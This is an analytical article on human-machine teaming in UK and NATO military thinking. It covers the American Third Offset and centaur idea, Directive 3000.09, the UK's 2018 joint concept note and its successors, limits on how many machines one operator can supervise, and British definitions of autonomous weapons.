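# Human-machine teaming concepts in the United Kingdom and NATO

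## The American centaur idea and the vocabulary of human control

Human-machine teaming means dividing military work between people and AI-enabled machines so that together they do better than either would alone. The work might be sorting satellite images, planning a supply route or flying a crewed aircraft alongside drones. The United Kingdom and NATO took up the idea in the late 2010s, and their staffs have since written concepts and strategies and run trials. They disagree about some basic questions, such as whether the machine is a teammate or a tool, and how closely a person has to supervise it. Much of their vocabulary came from Pentagon officials, who promoted the idea from 2014 using the image of a centaur, half human and half machine.

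### The Third Offset and its five building blocks

In November 2014 the US Department of Defense announced that it was looking for a third "offset", meaning a way to cancel out an opponent's advantage by being much better at something else. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army. From the 1970s it relied on stealth aircraft, guided weapons and better sensors. By 2014 China and Russia had built much of this later technology for themselves, so the Pentagon wanted something new.

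Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense until 2017, did most of the explaining of the Third Offset. In May 2016 he said that it "basically hypothesizes" that advances in AI and autonomy will lead to "a new era of human-machine collaboration and combat teaming", as reported in Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016). Nobody had yet tested this prediction in a war.

Work had already broken the bet into five parts in a December 2015 speech, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). MITRE's *Third Offset Strategy*, a page from a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has a short summary of them. In plainer words, they are:

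- **Learning machines**, which train on large amounts of data and can then spot a pattern or react to an attack faster than a person could.
- **Human-machine collaboration**, in which a machine helps a person decide.
- **Assisted human operations**, in which equipment such as a wearable display makes an individual soldier more effective.
- **Human-machine combat teaming**, in which crewed and uncrewed systems fight together.
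- **Hardened semi-autonomous weapons**, which keep working when an enemy jams their signals.

Collaboration and combat teaming are easy to confuse. An F-35 pilot is collaborating with a machine when the helmet display combines data from sensors around the aircraft and the pilot acts on the resulting picture. An Apache helicopter crew directing a Gray Eagle drone is combat teaming, because the drone itself acts in the field. A decision aid does harm through a person who trusts it too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias, whereas an uncrewed vehicle can do harm directly, by going somewhere or shooting at something its crew did not intend.

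Work used the term more loosely than the list suggests. In November 2015, according to Breaking Defense (2015), he called the whole approach "human-machine teaming", but a month later teaming was one of five blocks. Allied documents mostly use the broad sense, so a British or NATO paper on "teaming" may be about a staff officer using software at a desk rather than robots on a battlefield.

By September 2016 Work was describing all five parts as pieces of one system. *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016) records a speech to the Air Force Association in which Work called for "collaborative human-machine battle networks" that would help commanders decide faster than ever before. Work told the same audience that the purpose was to enhance and speed up human control of forces, and that the Pentagon had no wish to build Skynet, the machine intelligence in the *Terminator*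 films. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* reports those remarks, together with Work's prediction that these networks would permanently change the "OODA loop". OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, the cycle that a fighter repeats in combat, and whoever completes it faster tends to win. Speed and human control may conflict, because if the advantage comes from completing the cycle faster than the enemy, every pause for a person to think reduces it.

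The label "Third Offset" faded after Work left office. The centaur lasted longer.

### Where the centaur came from

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion. Kasparov responded the next year by playing "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer during the game. In 2005 the website Playchess ran a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with powerful computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once.

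Kasparov later attributed the victory to process. Cramton and Stephen were weaker players than the grandmasters, who also used computers, but they were very good at steering their programs towards the positions that needed deeper analysis. Their better way of working outweighed the grandmasters' greater skill at chess. Chess players called these pairings of human and machine centaurs.

Robert Work opened his presentation of the Third Offset at the Reagan National Defense Forum in November 2015 with the Deep Blue match. Breaking Defense explained that the centaur idea appealed to a military audience because China could copy or steal American technology but could not simply copy American people. If the human half of the centaur was what won, the United States had a lasting advantage. Three years later, the UK's joint concept note on human-machine teaming also used the chess story.

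The centaur image combines two claims. The first is that people and machines have complementary strengths, with the machine supplying calculation and speed, and the person supplying judgement, context and a sense of the overall purpose. The second is that the human, as the head of the centaur, stays in charge. The 2005 tournament is some evidence for the first claim, at least for the chess programs of that time, but not for the second, because the freestyle teams had themselves decided that people would have the final choice of move. Whether the analogy applies to war is disputed.

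### In, on and out of the loop

Most arguments about control use three phrases, which describe what a person does when a weapon picks a target and attacks it.

With a human *in the loop*, a weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and nobody supervises the individual attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these phrases to the Pentagon's official categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous, and autonomous weapon systems.

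Having a human "in the loop" requires less control than the phrase suggests. A "fire and forget" missile qualifies because a person chose the target, even though the missile then guides itself and nobody can call it back. A ship's Phalanx gun shooting down incoming missiles in automatic mode has a human "on the loop", because a sailor at the console can stop it but may have only a few seconds to do so. The terms describe where a person sits in the sequence without specifying whether that person has the time and information to act effectively.

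Whether a person is "in" or "out of" the loop also depends on how broadly the loop is defined. Suppose a commander sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for an hour and destroy any radar it finds. The commander is out of the loop for each strike, but in the loop for the decision to attack radars in that place at that time.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains the main American rules for weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It replaced the original November 2012 directive in January 2023. Designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

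That sentence does not require a human in the loop, though people often read it that way. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes "judgment" from manual control of the weapon, and takes it to mean human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. "Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, since US officials hold that the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations. A fully autonomous weapon can therefore satisfy the directive if people have made the right decisions beforehand. When the revised version came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

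The directive requires autonomous weapons to undergo realistic testing and to keep their attacks within the period and area their commander intended, or else break them off. Most also need approval from senior officials twice, before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including certain supervised ones that defend ships and bases against incoming fire, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit its use of waivers and to conduct the reviews openly. It also noted that the 2012 text defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", and that the 2023 text dropped the word "human". The new glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change is less worrying than it looks.

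The 2023 wording may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text annually after that. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". The nearest term is "controllability", meaning the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which is closer to a human on the loop than in it. In a letter to the defense secretary that month, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego asked what would protect soldiers and allies if the rewrite cut testing short or curtailed human judgement (Gallego, 2026). Outsiders would have trouble telling how much had changed in practice, because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the existing rules, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's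 plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) pointed out.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. Almost three weeks later, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the two-stage senior review in the present tense and treated revision as one of the remedies under debate. The 2023 text was therefore probably still in force then, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has replaced it since.

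Congress may write part of the directive's wording into law. A draft of the Senate's annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks unless the process includes "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would make some of the directive's testing rules law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Like the Pentagon, the drafters did not define the quoted phrase.

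Analysts also disagree about what should count as a weapon. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive should cover software that gathers sensor data, assigns targets and determines when to strike, as well as the drone that carries out the strike. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* makes the milder argument that the existing categories are sound but need tightening. If Bondar and Mande are right, Work's distinction between collaboration and combat teaming is less secure than it looked, because a program that serves as a decision aid when it recommends targets to an officer would be choosing whom to attack if the officer no longer made the decision.

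### How much force a document carries

The allied papers on teaming differ in authority, and treating them all as "the British position" or "NATO policy" makes them seem to contradict each other when they do not.

A *concept* is a non-binding description of how forces might fight in ten or twenty years, written to give planners something to test and debate. *Doctrine* describes how forces fight now. Officers learn it and commanders follow it, but they can use their judgement when circumstances call for something else. A *policy*, such as Directive 3000.09, states what a ministry and its armed forces must or must not do. A *national strategy* sets out a government's aims and priorities. It can shift a lot of spending, but it usually contains few rules that a soldier could break.

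Binding policies can still change. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced one example in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in a 2020 memorandum and added a detailed plan for "Responsible AI" in 2022. In January 2026, a new strategy kept the term but changed the instruction attached to it, directing that Responsible AI should use models free from suppliers' usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications.

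NATO takes political decisions by consensus, so a single government can block a text, and the wording tends to be what the most reluctant ally will accept. The alliance cannot legislate for its members, so each one has to put the commitments into effect through its own laws and policies. NATO has also published its AI strategies only as summaries. Outsiders can read the principles but cannot check what deadlines or obligations the full versions contain.

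### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In 2019 its member states, among them the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands, endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. "Human-machine interaction" may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, so long as the weapon's use complies with the law. The principles are political commitments with no legal force of their own, and they set no minimum level of human control. Many governments and campaigners wanted such a minimum,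 usually called "meaningful human control". The United States preferred the term "judgement", and its allies have had to decide how far to go along with that.

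## The UK's 2018 joint concept note on human-machine teaming

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), also known as Joint Concept Note 1/18, is the main British text on teaming. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre (DCDC), then the ministry's think tank, wrote it to guide the design of future forces and to help frame policy on automation and autonomy (preface, paragraph 1). Like any concept, it is not binding. DCDC offered it as a long-term view, looking ahead to 2035, rather than a forecast of particular weapons.

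DCDC argued that future military advantage would come from integrating people and machines into "war fighting systems that outperform our opponents". It called the machines "remote and automated systems" (RAS), a term covering uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submersibles. DCDC also expected software for headquarters and cyber operations to become steadily more important.

DCDC emphasised human-machine teams, rather than simply better machines, partly because it doubted Britain could stay ahead on technology alone. Commercial firms were outspending every government on AI (1.7), precise navigation and image recognition were becoming cheap enough for minor powers (1.10), and a black market in stolen AI systems would shorten anyone's lead (2.19). Advantage would therefore depend less on having the newest algorithm than on having "the most effective human-machine team" (3.13). But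 DCDC also wrote that whoever acquired the best AI would have a significant and perhaps permanent advantage (1.8). Both claims could be true, but a ministry guided mainly by paragraph 1.8 would spend more on computing power and specialists, while one guided by 3.13 would spend more on training and experiments.

### Augment, parallel, supersede

DCDC expected machines to arrive in three overlapping phases (2.3). In the *augment* phase, machines add to what forces already do. Most are remotely operated, and software helps with narrow jobs such as recognising faces, so commanders can amend their existing structures. In the *parallel* phase, machines work alongside older equipment as its equals, for example by watching an area continuously or delivering supplies. In the *supersede* phase, cheap and capable machines make some existing equipment obsolete. This may happen directly, as when an uncrewed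 fighter reacts faster than any pilot, or indirectly, as when a heavy armoured force runs out of fuel because swarms of small munitions have destroyed its tankers. DCDC gave no dates and thought nobody could predict them with confidence.

The concept note uses the shift from battleships to aircraft as its historical model. Between the world wars, navies invested mostly in battleships (2.4). Displacement almost tripled, the range of the main guns doubled and speed rose by half, but a battleship of 1939 still did the same job as one of 1914. Aircraft in 1914 were slow, short-ranged and lightly armed. They first scouted and directed fire for battleships, then operated beside them, and by 1941 dominated naval warfare from carriers (2.5 and 2.6).

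The comparison illustrates well how a mature technology can absorb a lot of money for small gains. It is weaker as a forecast, because DCDC picked a young technology that had succeeded. A planner in 1925 could have made much the same case for airships, which later failed. Naval aircraft were also cheap only if one leaves out the cost of the carrier. DCDC had better evidence from its own time. In 2017 an American general revealed that an ally had fired a $3 million Patriot missile at a $200 quadcopter (2.24). Even so, in its closing deductions DCDC calls for a mix of the "few and capable" and the "cheap and many".

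The third phase fits awkwardly with the case for teams, because if an uncrewed fighter wins by reacting faster than a person, adding a person may slow it down. DCDC answered that this depends on the setting. Machines would probably dominate simple areas of the battlefield containing only combatants (3.12). Even there, people would have to watch for unexpected interactions and intervene when events went beyond what the machines could handle (3.13), although people are bad at this kind of monitoring.

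### Why people make poor monitors

In paragraph 3.9, DCDC called it "simplistic" to assume that automation makes decisions easier or lets one person command more units. Automated systems tend to have hard limits, at which they may fail catastrophically or may detect the problem and hand it to a person who has not been paying attention and has no time to catch up.

Paragraph 3.10 describes two more human weaknesses. People lose skills they don't practise, including when a machine has taken over the task, and their attention wanders when they have only to watch. DCDC cited the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and the crew did not understand what was happening and stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the sea. DCDC also quoted an American general, Michael Vane, who described the vigilance problem as a day of boredom followed by a minute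 of panic.

DCDC's remedy was to give people more active work. They stay engaged when they search for something they can already describe or explore for anything odd, so designers should build operators' jobs around these tasks (3.11). The system should also track its operators' workload and take over some of their work when they have too much.

The difficulty remains, because DCDC still wanted people to supervise fast-moving machines. Its safeguard was automatic alerts that would arrive early enough for a person to understand the situation and act (4.11). There is some evidence that alerts help. *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, by Sycara and Lewis, describes experiments in which people running simulated search-and-rescue robots did better when the robots signalled that they were in difficulty. Showing operators only the oldest request worked less well than showing them the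 whole queue. But a robot can only ask for help if it detects that something is wrong, so alerts do not address the first kind of failure in paragraph 3.9, where the machine exceeds its limits without recognising them.

### Dividing the work

Chapter 4, which DCDC called the heart of the concept, opens with the 2005 freestyle chess tournament and a long quotation from Kasparov about the better process of the amateurs who won (4.1). DCDC concluded that the future would be more complicated than machines beating humans. It then cited evidence closer to war, from accidents with automated American air defences and from British government research on variable autonomy, the ability to raise or lower how much a machine does by itself. DCDC read both as showing that well-integrated people are critical in guarding against unexpected catastrophic error (4.2).

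DCDC proposed choosing tasks for machines by asking how readily someone could codify them (4.3). It considered mental difficulty a poor guide, though people tend to assume that mentally demanding work is the hardest to automate. The clearer the rules, the measures of success and the features to recognise, the better a machine is likely to do. Accountancy, insurance estimates, legal document review and medical diagnosis were therefore proving automatable, while waiting at tables and caring for elderly people were not.

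In paragraph 4.4, DCDC rejected turning this rule into a procurement policy of automating everything that can be codified and giving people whatever is left. It argued that this approach tends to produce systems that are cheap but "less resilient or effective". Most of the reasons are in chapter 3. The leftover jobs are likely to include monitoring, which people do badly, and rare emergencies, for which they will be out of practice. A ministry that automates a process may also lose the staff who understood it. In the closing deductions, DCDC went further and called such systems "neither resilient nor effective", but it offered no extra evidence for the change.

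In paragraph 4.4, DCDC also promised "significant staff efficiencies" from automating codified, data-heavy roles. This was close to the approach it condemned, in which designers automate what they can and fit people around the machine. But DCDC wanted designers to start with the whole job, including what it involves when things go wrong, and only then decide what people and machines should each do.

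DCDC's broad division of work between machines and people followed from the rule. Machines were good at sorting large amounts of structured data, at analysis with fixed answers and at predictable movement (4.5). People were better with ambiguity, unfamiliar problems and context (4.6). DCDC gave a soldier's job of assaulting a building as an example of work that would be among the last to be automated (4.7). The soldier has to open doors, climb ropes and shift debris, which are simple tasks for a person and very hard for a robot. The soldier also has to decide whether someone with a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked one up.

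### Mission command with adjustable machines

Mission command is a style of leadership in which a commander explains what to achieve and why, and leaves subordinates to work out how. The commander balances subordinates' freedom to use their initiative against the need to coordinate everyone's efforts. In paragraph 4.9, DCDC applied the idea to machines. A future force would have many machines for each person, so commanders would continually adjust how much the machines did alone, weighing speed and precision against risk. Humans would remain responsible for assessing the risk.

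DCDC regarded the ability to "park" machines on easy tasks as fundamental, because a person who is busy steering has no capacity left to think about the wider fight (4.10 and 4.11). For example, suppose one operator has four drones over a town. Three circle on automatic control, a low-risk task that suits a machine. The fourth has found something under a bridge, so the operator takes manual control, flies it in for a closer look, and then returns it to automatic control.

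DCDC also wanted control of machines to pass between people. A drone that only one operator can fly is useful only when that operator is well placed to use it, so DCDC proposed a pool of machines that many people could call on (4.12). Preset limits would restrict what each person could do. For example, a watchkeeper in an operations room might briefly control a drone's camera to point out a target to the pilot, but could not fly the aircraft (4.13).

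The comparison with mission command is limited because the narrow AI that DCDC had in mind could not understand the purpose of an order or notice when the order no longer served it, as a good lieutenant would. Adjusting its autonomy is more like setting a cruise control than briefing a subordinate. An overloaded operator may also not notice the overload, and so may not make the adjustment. If the system itself takes over work at that point, as paragraph 3.11 suggests, it becomes more independent just when the operator is least able to supervise it. DCDC did not discuss how to prevent that.

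### How many machines can one person run?

A box beside paragraph 4.11 contains the note's only figures on span of control, the number of machines or subordinates that one person can direct effectively. According to the box, people can hold about seven items in working memory, but only two or three if the items keep changing. British Army doctrine limits a commander to five subordinate groupings.

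In 2016 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and the defence company Qinetiq ran trials of "collaborative autonomy" to see whether operators could cope with four or five systems at once, provided that none needed concentrated attention. Operators could keep watching four video feeds from circling drones. But flying one drone through difficult terrain while avoiding threats took all of an operator's attention, and the operator then ignored the other systems, intentionally or not.

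DCDC gave no reference for these trials, and did not state how many operators took part or what counted as coping. The trials may have been connected with Unmanned Warrior, a Royal Navy exercise in October 2016. Unmanned Systems Technology's *QinetiQ wins £4.2m contract for multiple unmanned vehicle control system* (2015) describes a Dstl contract for a control system to be used in that exercise. The system was meant to reduce the number of screens and the burden on operators. The organisations and year match those of the trials, but the link is unconfirmed.

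At the end of the box, DCDC wrote that one person can effectively control 80 or more drones if the swarm appears to its operator as a single entity. The footnote cites *Scaling-up Human Control for Large UAV Teams*, a 2006 chapter by Lewis, Polvichai and colleagues that DCDC dated to 2004. The chapter is about "wide area search munitions", a cross between a drone and a bomb that searches for a target and destroys it by hitting it.

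The same group worked on such weapons for the US Air Force, whose sponsors imagined hundreds or thousands of them flying in support of troops, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Cooperative Attack Munition Real Time Assessment*. In a related paper, *Coordinating very large groups of wide area search munitions*, Scerri, Liao and colleagues (2004) demonstrated their software with 200 munitions supporting a crewed aircraft. The munitions were almost certainly simulated, since nobody was flying 200 at once in 2004. DCDC mentioned neither the munitions nor how the trials were run.

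The gap between five and 80 comes from the kind of control involved. Sycara and Lewis, who both worked on the munitions research, borrowed a notation from computer science to explain it:

- **O(1)** control takes the same effort however many robots there are. The operator draws a search area on a map, and the robots divide it among themselves.
- **O(n)** control takes effort in proportion to the number of robots, because each needs its own attention.
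- **O(>n)** control takes more than proportional effort, because the robots depend on each other. If two robots are pushing a box, correcting one means correcting the other, and then the first again.

The Dstl trials appear to involve O(n) control, and the swarm of 80 O(1) control. But designers have to fix most of an O(1) swarm's behaviour in advance, so the operator can give it only fairly simple commands. Sycara and Lewis also class approving targets as an O(n) task. An operator could send 80 munitions to a valley with one command, but if a person had to approve each target, the work would grow with the number of targets. Anyone who cites the figure of 80 as evidence that people can control large armed swarms should explain who approves the strikes.

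Researchers on human-robot interaction have a simple formula for the O(n) case, called fan-out. It does not appear in DCDC's note, but it makes the trial results easier to understand:

machines per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine performs acceptably after its operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. If a drone can run unattended for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to four others in the meantime, and so can run 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 drones in total. If harder work raises the attention each drone needs to 60 seconds, the total falls to 60 ÷ 60 + 1 = 2. A drone that needs constant steering has a neglect time of zero, so the operator can run only that one, which is what Dstl and Qinetiq saw in difficult terrain.

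Variable autonomy affects the other term, neglect time. Better automation that raised neglect time to three minutes would let the same operator run 13 drones at 15 seconds each. Sycara (2016) calls fan-out an upper bound with many practical limits. If operators need five seconds to remind themselves what each drone was doing, an operator who could run five drones can run only four. The formula also assumes that the machines need help one at a time. In a war, they may well all need it at once, because the same jamming or ambush affects every one of them.

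Later experiments mostly support this. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) reported that people guiding robots from point to point in a search-and-rescue simulation were at or beyond their limit with 12. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) found that one operator could supervise up to 15 drones with moderate automation but could manage the missions and sensors of only three. In a British Army swarming trial, one operator ran four drones by tasking each individually, or six with a system that planned autonomous missions.

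American researchers have since gone well past 80 with real vehicles. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* describes an exercise at Fort Campbell in which one person directed 130 aircraft and ground robots as a collective. Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker studied the workload of swarm commanders, and Mobility Engineering Tech summarised their research in *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. Their workload estimates, based on signs such as heart rate and speech, often crossed the threshold for overload, although the commander still completed the missions. According to ZME Science, the usual trigger was having to invent new tactics or reassign tasks, and the number of robots mattered less. This supports DCDC's view that human thinking is the scarce resource.

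### Trust and the illusory decision

DCDC treated trust as a limit on capability because a force will use its machines only as far as people trust them (4.16). It named four sources of trust (4.17). *Mechanical understanding* is knowing how the system works. *Predictability* is being able to anticipate what the system will do, including when its data are faulty. *Familiarity* comes from seeing the system work well many times, and is partly emotional. *Context* is the setting in which the system is used. For example, people who trust a car on a dry road drive it more cautiously on ice.

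People trust machines for these reasons, which may not be good ones. Familiarity is the clearest example, because a hundred successful exercises may make a crew confident in a system that an enemy has since learned to fool. The first two sources of trust are also hard to obtain with modern AI because, as DCDC had acknowledged earlier, many advanced techniques are unpredictable and cannot explain their decisions (2.2).

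DCDC argued, citing a 2003 workload study by Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens, that if reliability drops, trust falls faster when there are many machines per operator, and that distrust then adds to the operator's workload (4.18). Suppose each drone raises one false alarm an hour. An operator with two drones investigates a false alarm every half hour. With 20 drones, there is one every three minutes, and the operator soon starts checking everything or ignoring the alarms. Distrust also reduces the number of drones one operator can run (the fan-out). An operator willing to leave a drone alone for only 30 seconds, rather than 60, can run three drones instead of five.

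DCDC was also worried about too much trust. In paragraph 4.19, it warns against letting AI filter information so that only one rational choice is left, "leading to the illusion of a human made decision". If, for example, a program reduces 400 radar contacts to a single threat and recommends a single response, the officer who approves it is formally in the loop but has seen nothing that could support a different answer. This is a stronger objection than automation bias because even a careful, sceptical officer would approve.

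DCDC argued that future sensors would produce more data than people could handle, and pictured commanders using an AI interface that displayed only useful, "pre-filtered" information (2.12). Some filtering is unavoidable, so the practical issue is whether commanders can see what the program left out and have time to look. DCDC called for standards, certification and ways to demonstrate "meaningful human accountability", but did not work out what these would require. Accountability is also a weaker demand than control, because a ministry can hold an officer accountable for a decision the officer never really made.

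DCDC was wary of legislating early. It cited a Nevada law that defined an autonomous vehicle as one that substituted AI for human decisions. The definition also covered cars with crash avoidance and anti-lock brakes (4.21), and legislators soon repealed the law. DCDC also raised the possibility that some highly automated weapons might one day comply with the law of armed conflict better than people do, and that a state might then struggle to justify not using them (4.22).

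### What came from America

DCDC took the chess story from the same source as the Pentagon, organised a chapter around the OODA loop, and opened with the American analyst Paul Scharre's line that the winner of the robotics revolution would be whoever "figures out how to best use it". But it discussed the Third Offset only in footnote 35, where it described the programme as the one best known to British military audiences and said its main elements mirrored Russian and Chinese programmes announced earlier. On that account, all the major powers were pursuing teaming, and it did not belong to the United States in particular.

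DCDC worried about a shortage of skilled people in the UK, and called this the major strategic issue for every country and company (1.11). It did not make the American argument that people are an advantage no rival can copy, or use the word "centaur" in the note.

The larger change is that DCDC put more effort than Robert Work into asking whether teams of people and machines would work, and therefore into training, assurance and the limits of attention. Work had mostly described what such teams would be able to do. DCDC also wanted planners to judge quality by the force as a whole rather than by each aircraft or vehicle, with adaptability as the main test (4.14). That suits a medium-sized military. The first benefit of AI and robotics that DCDC listed was the chance to increase mass without a matching increase in soldiers (1.2), and Britain has fewer soldiers than the United States.

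### The narrow-AI condition

DCDC limited the note to the era of narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. "When, or if," people approach artificial general intelligence, the note's assumptions and deductions "will no longer be valid". DCDC defined artificial general intelligence as a machine that can do everything a human brain can do, and do it equally well (preface, paragraph 5).

AI in 2026 fits neither category well. A single general-purpose model can interpret a photograph, summarise a report, write software and do research-level mathematics, with no retraining between tasks. That is not narrow in DCDC's sense, although no model yet does everything a person can. DCDC's list of machine weaknesses has aged unevenly:

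| Weakness listed in 2018 | Position in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|
| Images, sound and other unstructured data (4.5) | Largely overtaken. DCDC had already noted that machines were beating people at image recognition. |
| Understanding road scenes and predicting how people will behave (4.5) | Partly overtaken. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, within set areas. |
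| Problems unlike the training data (4.6) | Much reduced. Models handle many unfamiliar tasks from instructions alone, but can still be confidently wrong. |
| Losing old skills when learning new ones (4.6) | Less of an obstacle in practice, because one model can hold many skills and take on new tasks without retraining. |
| Judging context and ambiguity (4.6) | Much improved for written material. Unproven in combat, where facts are missing and the enemy is trying to mislead. |
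| Doors, ladders, debris and fine handling (4.5 and 4.7) | Mostly still true. Robots have improved but do not match a soldier inside a building. |
| Doctored inputs that fool a machine (3.4 to 3.6) | Still true. |

DCDC's boldest forecast, that people would stay ahead at understanding context "for a long time" (4.6), now looks doubtful for staff work. Its rule about codifiable tasks also holds less well, because models produce good summaries and useful criticisms of plans even though nobody can write down the rules for either. The rule still works for physical tasks and, in a looser form, for any task where success is easy to check.

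DCDC's condition was that people "approach" general AI, not that they reach it, so there is a fair case that some of the note has already lapsed. Each deduction is better judged by what it depends on. The advice on dividing work depends on what machines cannot do, and needs rewriting. The passages on boredom, fading skills and overload are based on human limits, which have not changed since 2018. The warning about illusory decisions has become more pressing, because a fluent and usually correct adviser is harder to overrule than a crude one.

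### What became of the follow-up work

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Command and control in the future* (2024), the ministry began releasing short papers in February 2024 to prepare for a new joint concept note on command and control, which it expected to publish "in late 2024". The fourth paper, added in May, covered how people teamed with machines make decisions. It placed decisions on a scale from human-only to fully autonomous and discussed problems that DCDC had barely addressed in 2018, such as language models that invent facts.

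The promised note did not appear in 2024. That July, DCDC became a new organisation called Defence Futures, and later Defence Futures and Force Design, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Futures* page. The successor, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025), came out on 8 September 2025 under a slightly different label, as Joint Capability Concept Note 1/25. Its list of underpinning documents includes all five preparatory papers. Two weeks later the ministry marked the older command note, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Future of Command and Control* (2017), as withdrawn on its web page.

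The 2018 note covered 17 years. Its successor on command stops at about 2030 and describes anything later as "highly speculative" given the pace of technological change. It also moves away from the OODA loop, which it describes as suited to situations with predictable causes and effects (4.15), and proposes a cycle with more emphasis on trying something, observing the result and adjusting.

The concept note suggested three uses for AI in a headquarters: assessing how other parties are likely to behave, helping to design a campaign, and following the staff's discussions to point out inconsistencies in their reasoning (4.19). The third use partly addresses the problem of the illusory decision, because software that criticises a plan or suggests alternatives gives an officer something to disagree with. The note also accepted that AI could "largely replace human effort" in some activities, provided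 that a person kept overall control and accountability (4.20). It did not repeat DCDC's objection to automating whatever can be automated and leaving the rest to people, and it gave no figures for how much one person can supervise.

The 2018 note remains in circulation. In May 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence's page for it carried no withdrawal notice. The 2025 publication lists the note among the works it builds on, without mentioning the note's narrow-AI condition.

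## How the UK defines autonomy and what human involvement it promises

British ministers have long said that the UK has no autonomous weapons and does not intend to build any. Which weapons this rules out depends on what they mean by "autonomous", and that meaning has changed since 2018.

### A test no weapon could pass

The lexicon of the 2018 concept note on human-machine teaming reprints two official definitions. An *automated* system responds to input from its sensors by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An *autonomous* system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It perceives its surroundings and chooses between courses of action without depending on human oversight, though a person may still supervise it. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

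The UK definition of autonomy is very hard to meet because it requires "understanding". No weapon in 2018 understood what its commander wanted, so none counted as autonomous, however little people were involved in its attacks. The UK Ministry of Defence could therefore repeat in the note that it neither operated nor planned to develop lethal autonomous weapons, while accepting that systems such as Phalanx, a ship's gun, were "very highly automated". Under the American categories, however, Phalanx is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon when it fires in automatic mode.

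The two definitions also leave out some weapons. A drone that had learned from thousands of photographs to recognise tanks, and attacked any tank it found, would not be automated in the lexicon's sense, because nobody wrote the rules it uses and nobody can fully predict its choices. It would not be autonomous either, because it doesn't understand anyone's intent. Much of the international argument was about weapons of this kind.

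In Annex A, the ministry conceded that there was no agreed boundary between automation and autonomy, and described three ways people use the word "autonomy". In technical discussions, a machine is autonomous if it can complete its task without continuous human control, so even a landmine may qualify. In legal and ethical debates, autonomy often means agency, which the ministry thought no machine would possess in the era of narrow AI. The third sense is relative and describes how much a machine does alone in each of its functions. For example, a drone might navigate without help but need permission to fire. The ministry considered this relative sense "often more useful", and variable autonomy is based on it. But the ministry's promise about weapons relied on the strictest sense of the word.

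### The objections of 2018

A month before the note appeared, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had asked the government to change the definition. The committee called it "clearly out of step" with other countries' definitions and set an eight-month deadline, according to *Lords AI committee*, published by the British campaign group Article 36. Army Technology reported that the peers also warned that without an agreed definition the UK might end up "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory".

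Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) argues that, with such a demanding definition of autonomy, a state can sound progressive by promising not to build weapons that are technologically out of reach, without limiting the weapons it can build. The paper adds that the definition had kept Britain from contributing much to the UN talks, where other governments were discussing nearer-term technology.

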